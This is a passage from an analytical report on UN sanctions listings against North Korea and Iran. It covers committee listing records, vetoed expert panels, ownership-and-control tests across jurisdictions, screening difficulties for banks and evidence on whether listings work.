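| 2006 | 0 | 10 (Council) |
| 2007 | 0 | 13 (Council) |
| 2008 | 0 | 12 (Council) |
| 2009 | 8 (committee) | 0 |
| 2010 | 0 | 40 (Council) |
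| 2011 | 0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 3 (committee) | 3 (committee) |
| 2013 | 8 (Council) | 0 |
| 2014 | 1 (committee) | 0 |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 22 (Council) | 0 |
| 2017 | 12 (Council) | 0 |
| 2018 | 21 (committee) | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 78 |

The North Korea committee added 33 of the 75 names on its list, and did so on only five dates. Even in 2017, a busy year, Security Council Report counts only eight amended entries, compared with 52 new people and bodies, nearly all of them named in Council resolutions.

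The Security Council and its committee listed most of the North Korean names soon after a nuclear test or a rocket launch. The committee made its first three listings on 24 April 2009, eleven days after the Council condemned a launch, and added five more after the nuclear test that May. It listed Green Pine two years after the panel's report on the company, but less than three weeks after North Korea tried to launch a satellite. The resolutions of 2013, 2016 and 2017 also followed tests or launches. The panel's work probably affected which names were ready when members agreed to act, but it had much less influence on when they agreed.

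The committee last added people and companies to the North Korea list on 30 March 2018, when it listed one person and 21 companies, mostly in shipping and trade. The totals were still the same after the correction of March 2024. North Korea resumed testing long-range missiles in 2022, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution that the United States proposed in response, and launches no longer led to new listings.

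### What became of the panels' recommendations

The committees acted on some of the panels' recommendations quickly and on others not at all. The table covers recommendations from five reports.

| Panel and year of report | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2011 | List Behineh Trading Company | Listed in April 2012 |
| Iran, 2011 | Seek more information on Hafiz Darya and Sapid, with a view to listing them | Neither listed |
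| Iran, 2012 | List two entities involved in arms shipments | Yas Air and SAD listed in December 2012 |
| Iran, 2013 | List Pentane Chemistry Industries | Not listed |
| North Korea, 2015 | Add 34 companies as parts of OMM | Mostly not adopted; the Council listed 31 ships in March 2016 |
| North Korea, 2017 | Add Taeryonggang as an alias of Namchongang | Added in June 2017 |
| North Korea, 2017 | List the Pyongyang office of Pan Systems | Not listed |

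The successful recommendations in the table took between four months and a year. That is slow for a bank that needs the name today, but it shows that the committees could act within months when members agreed, so paperwork can't be the main reason the other recommendations failed. These few well-documented cases don't give a reliable success rate for everything the panels proposed.

A committee might also hesitate to list many shell companies. Each of the 34 OMM companies had to be linked to OMM separately, and some members doubted the links.

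### Why members object

Some members have partners or businesses to protect. Many of the fronts the North Korea panel described had offices in China, so listing them would have required China to freeze assets and close offices on its own territory. Russia gained a similar interest when it began getting arms from North Korea for its war in Ukraine. Kenyon (2026) notes in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* that the North Korea panel's last report described several Russian violations. Russia ended that panel soon afterwards.

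The United States makes the same accusation about Iran. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, quotes the American ambassador as saying that Russia and China had tried to neutralise the Iran committee to divert attention from their own violations. VOA also reports that Russia had acquired Iranian missiles and, in January 2026, had supplied Iran with attack helicopters. The United States is not a neutral source, and none of this proves why Russia and China voted as they did, but a government that breaks sanctions has an obvious reason to oppose independent investigators.

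Members can also delay a panel's findings. The UN Panel of Experts dated its first North Korea report 12 May 2010, but the Council did not circulate it until 5 November, almost six months later. Press reports blamed China for the delay. Both panels' reports of May 2011 first reached the public through leaks. Publishing a report partly makes up for an outdated list. Once a report is public, a bank can check its customers against the names in it, even if the committee never adds those names to the list.

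Russia and China give other reasons, and some of them have merit. Russia said in 2016 that it had seen no evidence connecting some of the ships to OMM. The panel said in 2010 that it relied on verified documents and, where possible, on what its experts had seen. But it often couldn't visit the companies, it sometimes relied on weak evidence such as old trade websites, and much of its information came from governments hostile to North Korea. Still, doubts about evidence don't explain every refusal, as the case of Pentane showed.

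Russia also objects to sanctions that have no end date. The North Korea sanctions have none, so lifting them would take a new Council decision, which any permanent member could veto. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reports that Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, accused Western members of refusing to reconsider sanctions on North Korea and three African countries, even though the original reasons for them had become less relevant. This argument is rather weak for North Korea, whose nuclear arsenal has grown since 2006. But Russia's objection helps explain why the list is neglected, since a government that wants to end the sanctions has little reason to keep the names accurate.

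China says that formal Security Council meetings on the Iran sanctions get in the way of a settlement. Its representative argued in 2026 that meeting on an item that had already ended deepened divisions and damaged the atmosphere for negotiations (United Nations, *Non-proliferation*, meeting transcript).

### The end of the North Korea panel

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted for the renewal and China abstained. Russia said the panel relied on biased Western information and wanted the sanctions themselves to come up for regular renewal. The mandate ran out on 30 April.

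The sanctions and the committee remained in place, and the committee could still correct its list. Another United Nations notice of an amended entry (2024) records a correction to one person's details on 17 September, more than four months after the panel closed. But the committee had lost its investigators, so it depended on governments to find new names and front companies.

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the investigative work. They were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team investigates and reports on breaches of the UN sanctions on North Korea, but it isn't a UN body and has no mandate from the Council. Its first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia.

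### The Iran committee after snapback

The Iran committee has been unable to correct even the old entries that returned to the list in September 2025. In April 2026 the United States asked for updates to some entries, and China and Russia apparently opposed the request, according to Security Council Report. Both governments hold that the committee no longer exists, and approving a correction would imply that it does, so they could have opposed the updates even if they accepted the new details. Recording a listed man's death could therefore be as hard as listing a new company.

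China and Russia also rejected the people the UN Secretariat proposed for the panel. Because appointments require consensus, as Nichols notes, the restored panel never had any members.

Russia and China can't stop the Council from discussing the sanctions, but they can veto the renewal of a panel. On 12 March 2026 eleven members voted to hold a meeting on the committee's work, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The meeting went ahead because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes. On 17 September the members voted the same way on a US proposal to extend the panel's mandate for a year, but this time the two votes against were vetoes and the proposal failed, as Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports. The mandate expired on 26 September.

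The veto changed little in practice because the panel had never started work. The committee has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, so Russia and China can't end it by vetoing a renewal, but they can still stop it from making decisions.

After the vote, the United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel and concentrate on getting a chair appointed and the listings updated, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Both steps need the agreement of Russia and China, so the two countries can block them too.

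### How the Iran dispute affected the other lists

The argument over the Iran committee also left the North Korea committee without a chair. Council members negotiate the chairs of all their committees as a package, and nobody takes up a post until they agree on all of them. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that China and Russia refused to include the Iran committee in the 2026 package, while France, the United Kingdom, the United States and others insisted on it. By June the Council had gone longer without committee chairs than at any time since it began recording these appointments in 1979.

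The United States raised the first objection to that year's package, apparently opposing Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti committee because of tensions between the two countries' presidents. Colombia gave up the bid in December 2025, but members then could not agree on Iran.

Colombia later proposed choosing the Iran committee's chair separately from the others. Members would informally agree on a chair, the committee would meet to appoint them, and the Council would then announce the other chairs. Most members accepted this, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had opposed separating the posts. China and Russia were apparently unwilling because the plan required the Iran committee to meet.

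A missing chair affects a list because the chair handles proposals to add or remove names and follows up on them. In 2026 the Council's president, who changes monthly, did the urgent work instead. Presidents generally processed new listing requests, but they had their own duties and could decline tasks they disagreed with. For example, China chose not to circulate the Iran committee's report during its presidency in May, so Colombia circulated it in June. Security Council Report adds that some members seemed to want the committees to do less, because there would be less pressure to reach a deal if the committees worked normally.

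In August the ten elected members and the five due to join in 2027 publicly complained about the deadlock. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict, told Massoud that Russia was retaliating for the return of the Iran sanctions, with China's implicit support.

### What an outside body could do

The United States and its partners had already begun working on the Iran sanctions outside the Council. In January 2026 the United States met with 40 other countries in Prague to discuss how to apply the restored measures, according to Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2026). Several of those countries were to receive American technical help.

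*US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that by 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions on Iran. Two weeks earlier, the Associated Press had described one possibility, a team like the one that monitors sanctions on North Korea, which would include France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. By early December, no one had publicly announced that governments had created such a body.

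An outside team has some advantages over a UN panel. Russia and China can't veto its budget, reject its members or delay its reports. It also doesn't need to report its movements to a committee. The North Korea panel had to give its committee two weeks' notice and a draft itinerary for most trips, and a written report afterwards. Governments may share intelligence more readily with a team made up of allies.

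The team can publish a company's new name as soon as its members agree, and each member can add the name to its own sanctions list. That could spare banks in those countries years of waiting. But the team cannot add the name to the UN list. A Council member would have to propose it to the committee, and any of the other fourteen could object.

The North Korea team's findings may also persuade fewer governments than the UN panel's did. The panel's first report was harder to dismiss as Western propaganda because Russian and Chinese experts had signed it. The team's eleven members are the United States and ten of its close partners, and it has no Council mandate to cite when it asks China about a company registered in Dandong. Governments outside the group can still decline to freeze assets until the committee acts.

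## Does a listing already cover companies it does not name?

Legally, a listing often covers companies it does not name. Paragraph 12 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1737 (2006)* requires states to freeze the assets of the listed Iranian parties, of anyone "acting on their behalf or at their direction", and of entities they own or control, "including through illicit means". In 2010, Resolution 1929 applied nearly the same wording to the companies it added, including the three IRISL affiliates.

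Resolution 1718, on North Korea, covers any assets a listed party owns or controls "directly or indirectly", and the assets of anyone acting for it. Resolution 2094 of 2013 expressly added entities that a listed party owns or controls. This probably changed little, since a parent company indirectly controls what its subsidiary holds. These resolutions do not define control or set a percentage for ownership, so governments have written their own tests.

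A local law that copies the UN's wording can also narrow it. Better Regulation, a legal database, reproduces an EU measure on North Korea that repeats the UN's phrases but adds "as listed in Annex I". A strict reading limits those phrases to companies already listed there. The measure still covers subsidiaries, because it freezes everything a listed party indirectly owns or controls. But if an unlisted front belongs to someone else, its own money might fall outside the freeze.

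### Four cases

Suppose again that the Council has listed Larkfield Pumps, the invented company that buys vacuum pumps for a weapons programme.

If Larkfield re-registers as Northgate Engineering, it is still the same legal person, so the freeze continues without any new decision. A bank that releases the money because the name no longer matches breaches the sanctions. The freeze on Yas Air likewise covers Pouya Air if Pouya Air is the same company under a later name, as the US, British and Swiss lists indicate.

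Larkfield also owns 80 percent of a trading company abroad. The freeze covers that company even if it has never bought a pump.

The farm machinery dealer belongs to someone else but orders pumps on Larkfield's instructions. Resolution 1737 covers it too, because it is acting at Larkfield's direction. Paragraph 12 does not limit the freeze to the money for the pumps, so on a literal reading a state should also freeze what the dealer earns from tractors. A government would want good evidence of the instructions before doing that. The specifications that MITEC sent Pentane for the Arak valves are evidence of this kind.

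The sister firm is the hard case because the same ministry owns both companies, but Larkfield owns no part of its sister and gives it no orders. The freeze covers whatever a listed company controls, but not an unlisted ministry that owns the company or the ministry's other firms. KOMID's listing in 2009 therefore probably did not cover Green Pine. IRISL was not on the UN list, so ownership by IRISL was not enough to bring Hafiz Darya under the freeze.

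The Council can close this gap by listing the parent. Its first Iran list, the annex to resolution 1737, named the Defence Industries Organisation and one of its subordinates, 7th of Tir, so the freeze also covered any other company the organisation controlled. The same annex named three subordinates of the Aerospace Industries Organization but not the organisation itself, so the freeze would not have covered a fourth subordinate.

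The Council went further for North Korea in March 2016. Resolution 2270 extended the freeze to bodies of the North Korean government and ruling party, and to companies they control, if a state determines that they are associated with the nuclear or missile programmes. That can cover a sister firm without a new listing. But each state has to make that determination itself, and can decline if it doubts the evidence.

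### How large a stake is enough?

The United States has the simplest test. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests* (2014), a company is blocked (the American term for frozen) if blocked parties together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or through other companies. Control without that much ownership is not enough, except in a few programmes such as the one on Cuba. OFAC advises caution with companies that a blocked party controls by other means, since it may list them later. The US Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for its Entity List in 2025.

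In 2014, OFAC began adding blocked owners' stakes together. This reversed its earlier guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership*. A company now falls under the rule if two blocked owners hold 25 percent each.

The EU considers control as well as ownership. It changed its ownership threshold in 2024 from more than 50 percent to 50 percent or more, partly to match the American rule, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) explains. Guidance from the Council of the EU (2024) also adds listed owners' stakes together, so a company in which two of them hold 30 and 25 percent counts in principle as theirs. Signs of control include the power to appoint most of the board and the right to use the company's assets. A company can rebut the finding with evidence.

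The British rules, which HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) reproduces, apply if a listed party has any of the following:

- more than 50 percent of the shares or voting rights
- the right to appoint or remove most of the directors
- the ability, on any reasonable view, to have the company run as it wishes if it chose to.

Britain generally does not add up the stakes of different listed owners. OFAC and OFSI's *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026) describes an exception for owners who appear to have arranged their holdings to hide control, for example by agreeing to act jointly.

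The table shows whether each test covers a company, assuming that nobody has any power over it beyond what the first column states.

| Listed owners' stake | UN wording | United States | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner with 49 percent | Unclear | No | No | No |
| One owner with exactly 50 percent | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two owners with 25 percent each | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
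| Two owners with 49 percent each | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| One owner with 49 percent who can appoint most of the board | Yes, as control | No | Yes | Yes |

The British result for two listed owners with 49 percent each is odd, because together they own 98 percent of the company. OFSI's *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) mentions that the government is considering both a threshold of "50% or more" and adding stakes together. The government had not decided by August, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026).

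The American rule has an oddity of its own, in chains of companies. Once a company is half owned by a blocked party, it counts as blocked itself, and its own holdings count in full at the next step. If each of $n$ companies in a chain owns half of the next, and a blocked party owns half of the first, that party's economic share of the last company is

$$0.5^n$$

Suppose a blocked party owns 50 percent of one company, which owns 50 percent of a second, which owns 50 percent of a third. The party's economic share of the third company is 12.5 percent, yet all three companies are blocked. If the party instead owns 49 percent of one company, which owns all of a second, its economic share of the second is 49 percent, but neither company is blocked. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains that a company below the 50 percent threshold drops out of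 all later calculations, even if a blocked party controls it.

A control test can catch such a company, but someone has to judge who is really in charge. The Council of the EU suggests looking more closely when a listed party owns 40 percent and the other shareholders own 10 percent each. It gives the same advice when a listed owner drops below the threshold by selling even a few shares close to the date of its listing. Its other warning signs include a sale to a relative or former employee at an abnormal price, and a shell company set up around the time of the listing. The one-ship companies that took over OMM's fleet fit this last sign well.

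HM Treasury gives an example in which a listed founder transfers all of a company's shares to three associates and resigns. Nothing suggests that the founder still gives orders, but an earlier deed lets the founder replace most of the directors at any time. The Treasury uses this to illustrate control that a listed party could exercise but has not. The example is easier than most real cases, because the deed would probably meet the separate test about appointing directors. Without a deed, a bank would have to guess whether the associates would do as the founder asked.

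Ownership percentages are also of little help with North Korea, where trading companies generally belong to ministries, party offices or the army, and publish no lists of shareholders. It is more useful to look at who directs these companies, which the American rule doesn't take into account.

### Why banks miss companies that the freeze covers

CFATF's *Recommendation 7*, the Caribbean task force's copy of the global standard on such sanctions, calls on countries to require all people and companies to freeze assets "without delay and without prior notice". A freight agent has the same duty as a large bank but is far less able to find out who owns a customer.

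Both usually start by comparing names, and transliteration makes this harder. If a company's name has three words, and each has four plausible spellings in the Latin alphabet, the name can be written in $4^3 = 64$ ways. Most screening software can find near matches, so it will catch many of these. It is much less likely to connect a Korean name with the Chinese reading of the same characters, as with Ku'mhaeryong and King Helong.

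Looser matching finds more of these names but also produces more false alarms. For example, a bank might have a million customers, ten of whom are listed parties. If its software flags all ten but also wrongly flags one in 200 of the others, staff have to check about 5,010 alerts, of which only ten are correct. Stricter matching would reduce the number of alerts but miss more listed customers.

Name matching will not find a subsidiary with an unrelated name. To find one, a bank has to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* describes this as a shift from list screening to tracing owners. In 2026 the British government asked firms about their experience of judging control and received 42 responses. According to OFSI's *Ownership and control*, respondents reported higher costs when they had to decide on limited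 information, because they hired outside lawyers or passed decisions up to senior staff; few exporters would do either for an order of steel bellows.

### Companies with no known owner

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily a customer could get a company without revealing who owned it. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), they posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International standards require such firms to identify the real owner, normally from certified documents such as a notarised passport copy. The researchers varied the emails at random, so that some customers came from countries with little corruption and others had profiles that suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

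Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling the firms about the rules made no clear difference, but offering to pay extra for confidentiality made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

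The researchers did not buy companies from all these firms, and some might have asked for documents later. Many firms didn't reply, and some of those may have been refusing a customer they found suspicious. The percentages therefore don't measure the chance that any given firm would have sold an anonymous company. But someone setting up a front company needs only one willing firm, and the experiment leaves little doubt that there were many.

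Governments have since set up registers of beneficial owners, with mixed results.

| Place | What the register offers |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Public since 2016. Mandatory identity checks began in November 2025. |
| European Union | A 2018 law opened the registers to the public. The EU's Court of Justice struck down general access in November 2022, on privacy grounds. A 2024 law gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists, and states had until July 2026 to apply it. |
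| United States | Reporting to the Treasury began in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. |
| Hong Kong | Since 2018 companies have had to keep a record of their controllers. Law enforcement officers can inspect it, but the public cannot. |

Greenpine International and many of IRISL's shell companies were registered in Hong Kong. A bank can look up a Hong Kong company's directors and shareholders, but the shareholder may be another company or someone standing in for the real owner.

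Even with better checks, registers would miss some links between companies, because they typically record only people who own more than about a quarter of a company or control it by some other formal means. The farm machinery dealer could file a truthful entry that leaves out Larkfield, which is its customer and owns none of it.

### When the freeze reaches too far

A broader test is more likely to cover a company that has done nothing wrong. The United States and Britain can fine a firm for dealing with a frozen company even if the firm did not know it was frozen. HM Treasury suspects that this has led firms to drop customers who merely look risky, which harms lawful businesses.

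An open-ended control test is especially awkward where the state can direct almost any company. In 2023 the English Court of Appeal observed in *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* that, on the wording of the British test, Vladimir Putin might be deemed to control everything in Russia. The remark was not binding, and later judgments have read the test more narrowly. One, from 2024, distinguishes a legal right to control from control in practice, and control a person has now from control they could have in future.

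A company on a UN sanctions list can ask to be removed. In December 2006 the Council set up an office to receive these requests, in a resolution reprinted in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (2007), but the sanctions committees still decide them. If a bank freezes an unlisted company's assets because it considers the company an affiliate of a listed party, the company has no entry to remove, so it has to argue with the bank or its own government.

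The European courts have set the clearest limits. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was on the UN's list of people associated with al-Qaida from 2001. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on his assets because the EU had given him neither the evidence against him nor a fair chance to respond, and it held that carrying out a UN decision was no excuse. The EU then sent him a summary of the UN's reasons and kept the freeze. In 2013 the court ruled against the EU again, holding that at least one reason must be specific and supported by evidence, and that the authorities must prove the claim if the listed person contests it. The UN had already removed Kadi from its list in October 2012.

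IRISL challenged its listing in the same courts. The EU had listed it in July 2010 for supporting nuclear proliferation, relying on three shipments of Iranian arms. In September 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the listing because the shipments broke the arms ban but did not show support for the nuclear programme, and a risk of future nuclear shipments was not enough. The court also annulled the listings of IRISL's affiliates, including Hafiz Darya and Sapid, because the EU had listed them for their connection to a company that it had not properly listed.

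A government that wants to freeze an affiliate must therefore prove both its case against the principal and the affiliate's link to the principal. Ownership is usually the easiest link to prove. For companies that act on another's behalf, the Council of the EU recommends looking at whether a transaction fits the company's stated business, whether the company has acted for the listed party before, and whether credible independent sources show that it took instructions. Citing a 2019 judgment about HTTS, a Hamburg shipping company, the Council adds that acting on another's behalf must be proved separately from ownership or control. The file on the *Mu Du Bong*, with its management contract and years of inspection records, would probably meet this standard, but a shared address alone, as in the case of the steel bellows, probably would not.

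After IRISL's victory, the EU changed its criteria in October 2013 so that it could list companies for breaking the UN's arms ban, and in November it listed IRISL again over the same three shipments. The General Court upheld the new listings of IRISL and its affiliates in 2017, and the Court of Justice dismissed their appeal in 2019. The EU had already lifted these sanctions in January 2016 under the nuclear deal. It listed IRISL again in November 2024, under separate sanctions, for carrying drones and related goods to support Russia's war in Ukraine.

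## Does listing a company still achieve anything once it can change its name?

In Brookings Institution's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016), the transcript of a public event in Washington, Jim Walsh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives five reasons governments use sanctions: to deny a country weapons technology, to press it to change its behaviour, to gain something to trade away in negotiations, to punish it, and to bring down its government. A listing can cost a company a great deal of money and still achieve none of these aims. The company's losses, the state's access to the goods, and any change in the state's policy therefore have to be assessed separately.

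### What evasion costs

In 2011 the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea wrote that sanctions had made the country's nuclear programmes and arms trade "more difficult and expensive" but had clearly not stopped either. The UN Panel of Experts on Iran found that year that sanctions were constraining Iran's procurement and so slowing its nuclear and missile programmes.

The Iran panel inferred the effect of the financial sanctions partly from the trouble Iran took to get around them. It called Iran's methods, such as moving business from listed banks to unlisted ones, "expensive and time-consuming". One government estimated that Iran had tried and failed about ten times in two years to buy a foreign bank. This is good evidence that the sanctions made things harder for Iran, but the panel also noted that Iran still seemed able to pay for what its weapons programmes needed.

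Shipping became more expensive too. By 2011 the Lloyd's insurance market in London was not accepting new Iranian business, and Iran appeared to have found cover in Asia, possibly from insurers with less capital. IRISL lost five cargo ships to seizure, three in Singapore and one each in Malta and Hong Kong, because Iran had trouble obtaining financial services abroad. Iran had to spend foreign currency reserves to get them back.

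The UN list probably accounts for only a small part of this. The Council had listed three IRISL affiliates, while the United States and the European Union had listed IRISL itself. The panel received few figures from governments and said it was difficult to separate the effect of the UN's fairly narrow financial sanctions from that of the other measures.

North Korean companies turned to cash and barter. According to the UN Panel of Experts, managers working under KOMID and other listed companies collected cash in several countries, and couriers carried it in bulk to banks. Much of it ended up in deposits held for Tanchon, the listed bank. Trading this way is slow and risky for an arms business, but it leaves investigators with far fewer bank records.

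Intermediaries add costs of their own. Suppose that each of $n$ intermediaries adds a margin $m$ to the price and passes the goods on successfully with probability $q$. For each part that arrives, a buyer who pays in advance spends

$$\left(\frac{1+m}{q}\right)^n$$

times the original price. With three intermediaries, a margin of 10 percent and a success rate of 90 percent, that is about 83 percent more than buying directly. The order for the Arak valves passed through at least three such layers, and only about two-thirds of the valves reportedly arrived.

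A government can often afford these higher prices. Glocom's radios, for example, would still have been very profitable if their circuit cards had cost twice as much. Evasion is harder when only a few companies make a part and any of them might refuse to sell it. A paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) predicts that North Korea will need more of these highly specialised goods, and concludes that trying to block its purchases is still worthwhile.

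### A legal ground to act

A listing can still be used against a renamed company once someone proves the connection. A bank can then freeze the company's account without showing that a particular payment was for weapons. In the wire mesh case, neither the buyer nor the goods were on a list, so investigators had to work out what the mesh was for. If the Council had listed Pentane, proof that Pentane was the buyer would have been enough.

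Authorities have sometimes acted in time. The Philippines held the *Jin Teng* within three weeks of its short-lived listing, and the Australian Securities Exchange intervened before the venture involving Green Pine's sister company began mining.

In 2011 the UN Panel of Experts called designation "one of the most effective tools" for impeding illicit activity. It gave no supporting figures, and the recorded results are modest. In its early 2016 report, the panel wrote that only one state had reported inspecting and seizing an arms shipment connected to listed parties in the previous year.

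The sums frozen could also be small. One state told the panel in 2011 that it had frozen $170,000 from North Korea's Myohyang Bureau. At the time, North Korea needed at least $500 million a year to cover its trade deficit. The bureau was not on the UN list, so the freeze can't be credited to listing.

Seizures also depended on intelligence. In every North Korean case that states had reported by 2011, the inspecting country had advance warning about the cargo. A listing can give customs officers the authority to hold cargo, but they usually need a tip to know which cargo to inspect.

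### How sanctions may have attracted better middlemen

Walsh and John Park of Harvard had spent three years interviewing defectors who once worked for North Korea's state trading companies, which buy goods abroad for the government. They studied them as businesses, asking how the companies found partners, arranged insurance and paid for goods.

Their main finding was that sanctions had made North Korea's purchasing more sophisticated. Chinese companies saw that the trade had become riskier and asked for higher commissions instead of refusing it. The higher commissions attracted more capable companies, which could arrange transport and finance through other Chinese firms. These companies often let the North Koreans pay most of the price on delivery, so there was no large early payment for a bank to notice.

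An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Larkfield Pumps, the listed company from earlier examples, wants $100,000 of equipment. A middleman will accept the job if the commission at least covers the expected loss, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the damage that would follow. (The example leaves out the middleman's other costs.)

| Middleman | Chance of getting caught | Loss if caught | Lowest commission |
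|---|---|---|---|
| Small trader, before the listing | 5 percent | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| Small trader, after the listing | 20 percent | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| Established company, before and after | 1 percent | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The listing raises Larkfield's costs but also makes its supply more reliable. Before the listing, Larkfield uses the small trader because it is cheaper. Afterwards the established company is cheaper overall, so Larkfield switches to it and pays more than three times as much commission, but its order is less likely to be caught.

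If governments also pursued the established company, raising its chance of getting caught from 1 to 4 percent, it would want at least $40,000. Larkfield would then go back to the small trader, at four times the original commission and with a much higher risk of losing the goods.

Park and Walsh's interviews are rare evidence from people whose job was to get around sanctions. But defectors can't know what would have happened without the sanctions, and Park described another possible reason that North Korea found better middlemen. China's trade with North Korea rose sharply in the late 2000s, and he argued that agreements made during Premier Wen Jiabao's visit in October 2009 signalled to Chinese companies that this business was legal. North Korea also earned a great deal from coal and kept some of the money in China, where it could pay for purchases. Better middlemen might well have appeared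 in such a market even without the sanctions.

Some researchers thought that the middlemen were few enough to target. C4ADS, a research group that Park cited for its maps of these networks, counted 5,233 Chinese companies that traded with North Korea from 2013 to 2016, according to Fortune's *North Korea’s Complex Sanctions-Evading Network Could Be Defeated* (2017). By comparison, 67,163 exported to South Korea. But 5,233 is still far more than the 75 entities that the Council and its committee listed in twelve years. Park also stressed that the vast majority of the trade was harmless, so someone would first have to find the few companies that mattered.

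New suppliers can also appear after a listing that only partly restricts trade. Bai and Li (2026) studied 545 American firms between 2015 and 2023, before and after the United States put the Chinese technology company Huawei on its Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence to supply a listed company. Existing suppliers with other opportunities were more likely to leave, while financially flexible firms that had not supplied Huawei before were more likely to start. The study doesn't measure how much Huawei lost.

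### How much listed firms lose

The best measurements come from Russia, where many companies publish accounts. Ahn and Ludema (2017) compared companies that the United States and the European Union sanctioned from 2014 with similar unsanctioned companies. On average, a sanctioned company or one associated with a sanctioned party lost about a quarter of its revenue and more than half the value of its assets. In a set of slides, *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn adds that employment fell by a third. Ahn worked for the US State Department, which is not a neutral party, although the slides carry a disclaimer that they don't represent its views.

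Another comparison suggests that at least some of the damage is temporary. Gaur, Settles and Väätänen studied 180 sanctioned Russian firms, hundreds of their subsidiaries and more than 36,000 other businesses from 2011 to 2020 (as described in University of Florida, 2023). The sanctioned firms lost revenue and jobs in the short term, which the researchers attributed to the time it takes a firm to adjust.

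Governments can also protect the firms they need most. *The sword and the shield*, an article on the same sanctions, finds that strategically important firms did better than other sanctioned firms, and attributes this to the Russian state shielding them at its own expense. If so, the sanctions still cost the state money, but they do less damage to the companies that matter most to it.

Studies of this kind can count a transfer of business as a loss. Suppose a listed company earning $100 million a year passes a quarter of its business to an unlisted sister firm. A researcher who compares it with thousands of other companies will find a 25 percent loss, although the two firms together earn as much as before. Someone who looked only at IRISL's container business would have concluded that sanctions had destroyed it, but Hafiz Darya had taken it over. Both Russian studies included some related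 companies, which reduces this error but can't remove it if the new owner has hidden the connection.

A study can also underestimate the effect of sanctions. According to the slides, some business partners avoided subsidiaries in which sanctioned parties held less than 50 percent, even though the American rule did not cover them. If a study counts such subsidiaries as unsanctioned, their losses reduce the measured difference between sanctioned and unsanctioned companies.

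These results may not apply to companies on the UN lists. A large Russian company has shareholders, lenders and a well-known name to lose, while a North Korean front may have little more than a bank account. North Korea publishes no statistics on its trade or foreign accounts, so no one can make the same comparison for KOMID or Green Pine.

### Did the weapons programmes slow down?

The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea grew more pessimistic over time. In 2013 it believed that sanctions had "in all likelihood considerably delayed" the weapons programmes and had cut off significant funding for them. In its *Report of the Panel of Experts on North Korea* (2014), the panel saw no need for new measures to slow the programmes further. By early 2016, after a fourth nuclear test, it wrote of "serious questions about the efficacy" of the UN sanctions. OMM was still operating and could still get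 maritime insurance a year and a half after its listing.

These judgments don't necessarily conflict, because a programme can advance and still be years behind where it would otherwise have been. But no panel could observe a North Korea without sanctions, so the size of any delay is a guess. The timing of purchases makes the effect of sanctions even harder to judge. In 2011 the panel argued that North Korea's newly revealed uranium enrichment plant did not show that sanctions had failed, since the country might have obtained much of the equipment before they began.

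In 2016 the panel blamed governments more than the design of the sanctions. Only 42 of the UN's 193 members had reported on how they were applying the 2013 resolution, and 90 had never reported under any of the North Korea resolutions. Better enforcement might have produced better results. But the sanctions had been in place for almost ten years by then, and a measure that needs nearly every government to cooperate should be judged partly by how much cooperation it gets.

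Sanctions most clearly keep goods from a buyer when the goods are seized. In 2011 the UN Panel of Experts on Iran inspected 18 tons of aluminium powder that Singapore had seized, enough to make fuel for about 50 missiles. The seizure kept the powder from Iran, but tests showed that it was a controlled material, so Singapore could stop it without finding a listed company behind the order.

Broad bans on goods have had measurable effects elsewhere. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses customs records to study the export bans that Western countries imposed on Russia after February 2022. Russia's imports of the banned goods from those countries fell by 55 percent. Russia may have bought some of these goods from other countries instead, so the fall in its total imports of them could be smaller. The bans covered whole categories of goods, so a buyer couldn't escape them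 just by changing its name.

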